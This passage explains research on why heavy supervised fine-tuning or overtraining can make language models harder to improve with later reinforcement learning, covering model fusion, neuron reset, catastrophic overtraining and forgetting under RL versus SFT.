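Supervised fine-tuning can also make a policy too narrow before training on the first reward begins. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on worked mathematics solutions, with 2 or 32 passes through the data, and then applied GRPO. The longer training lowered the model's entropy from 0.184 to 0.024 and moved some parameters very far from their original values.

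Liu and colleagues propose two repairs, which they apply before reinforcement learning begins. The first, model fusion, averages the over-trained model's parameters with those of the base model, the version from before fine-tuning:

new parameters = 0.5 × over-trained + 0.5 × base

The second, neuron reset, works on a smaller scale. It finds the tokens at which the two models' entropies differ most and identifies the units that contribute most to the over-trained model's choice of those tokens. It then returns those units to their base-model values rather than new random values, which would erase what the model learned in pre-training.

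The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks, five in mathematics and three in other subjects.

| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes through the solutions | 9.1 | 17.0 | 7.9 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 | 4.9 |
| 32 passes, then both repairs | 5.4 | 17.5 | 12.1 |

The over-trained model scored highest of the three before reinforcement learning and lowest afterward, so a developer who chose by the earlier scores would have picked the wrong model. The repaired model went from lowest to highest. Fusion alone raised the final score to 17.0, which was most of the improvement. On the mathematics benchmarks, the repaired model scored 19.7, still slightly below the 20.0 of the model trained for 2 passes.

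On a tool-use task with Qwen3-8B, the differences were smaller. The average score after reinforcement learning was 53.8 for the moderately trained model, 52.5 for the over-trained model and 53.9 with the repairs.

Liu and colleagues call the problem a loss of plasticity. During reinforcement learning, the over-trained model had larger gradients than the moderately trained one, but its parameters moved less and its reward improved less. This suggests the network itself had become harder to train. But the over-trained model also had much lower entropy, so it sampled less varied answers, which could also explain the smaller improvement. The repairs changed both its parameters and its entropy, so only training both networks on the same answers would separate the two explanations.

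### Forgetting and learning speed

Longer pre-training can also make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, call this "catastrophic overtraining". They fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but scored about 2% lower on several standard benchmarks afterwards. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

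Most of this effect is forgetting, despite the paper's title. Springer and colleagues found that the longer a model had trained, the more a change of a given size damaged its existing abilities. They found the same pattern when they added random noise to the parameters of small models, even though models learn nothing from noise. Smaller updates reduce the damage but can also limit what the model learns from fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token model was up to 3% worse at following instructions, the skill it was being taught, but a lower final score does not show that it learned more slowly. Springer and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work.

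Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning in some settings. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used each method to train a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested the trained models on unrelated benchmarks. When the two methods reached the same score on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had kept much more of their earlier ability.

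In one study, forgetting depended mainly on how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from its original ones, as measured by the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence. This distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in language models.

On-policy learning keeps that distance small because the model trains on answers it already gives. Suppose a model gives two correct answers with probabilities of 30% and 10%, and is wrong the other 60% of the time. An ideal update that only removes the wrong answers leaves the correct ones at 75% and 25%. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations that contain only the rarer answer would move the model much further from where it started. Shenfeld and colleagues confirmed that the choice of answers was the deciding factor in forgetting. In their image experiment, supervised training on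 labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

In practice, policy gradient updates do not keep the ratio of 75 to 25, because they favor the more likely of two equally good answers. A model can therefore forget little and still lose the variety of answers it needs to learn a later reward. Ordinary accuracy does not measure this loss. Staying close to the original model may also slow learning if the next reward requires an answer that the model rarely gives.

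Shenfeld and colleagues found little forgetting, but they tested abilities that the models had before the new training. Cai and colleagues found that a second round of reinforcement learning could sharply reduce a skill that the first round had just improved.

Experiments that supply the answers are a better test of whether the network itself has become slower to learn. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems, then programming problems, then general questions, with 20 passes through each set of example answers. The optimiser restarted at each change of task, so only the parameters carried over. Later tasks became slightly harder to fit, but the models lost little of their ability to learn from the answers they were given. The sequence had only three tasks, however, far fewer than the thousands of image tasks on which Dohare and colleagues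 saw severe losses. The experiment also did not test whether the models could still find good answers for themselves.
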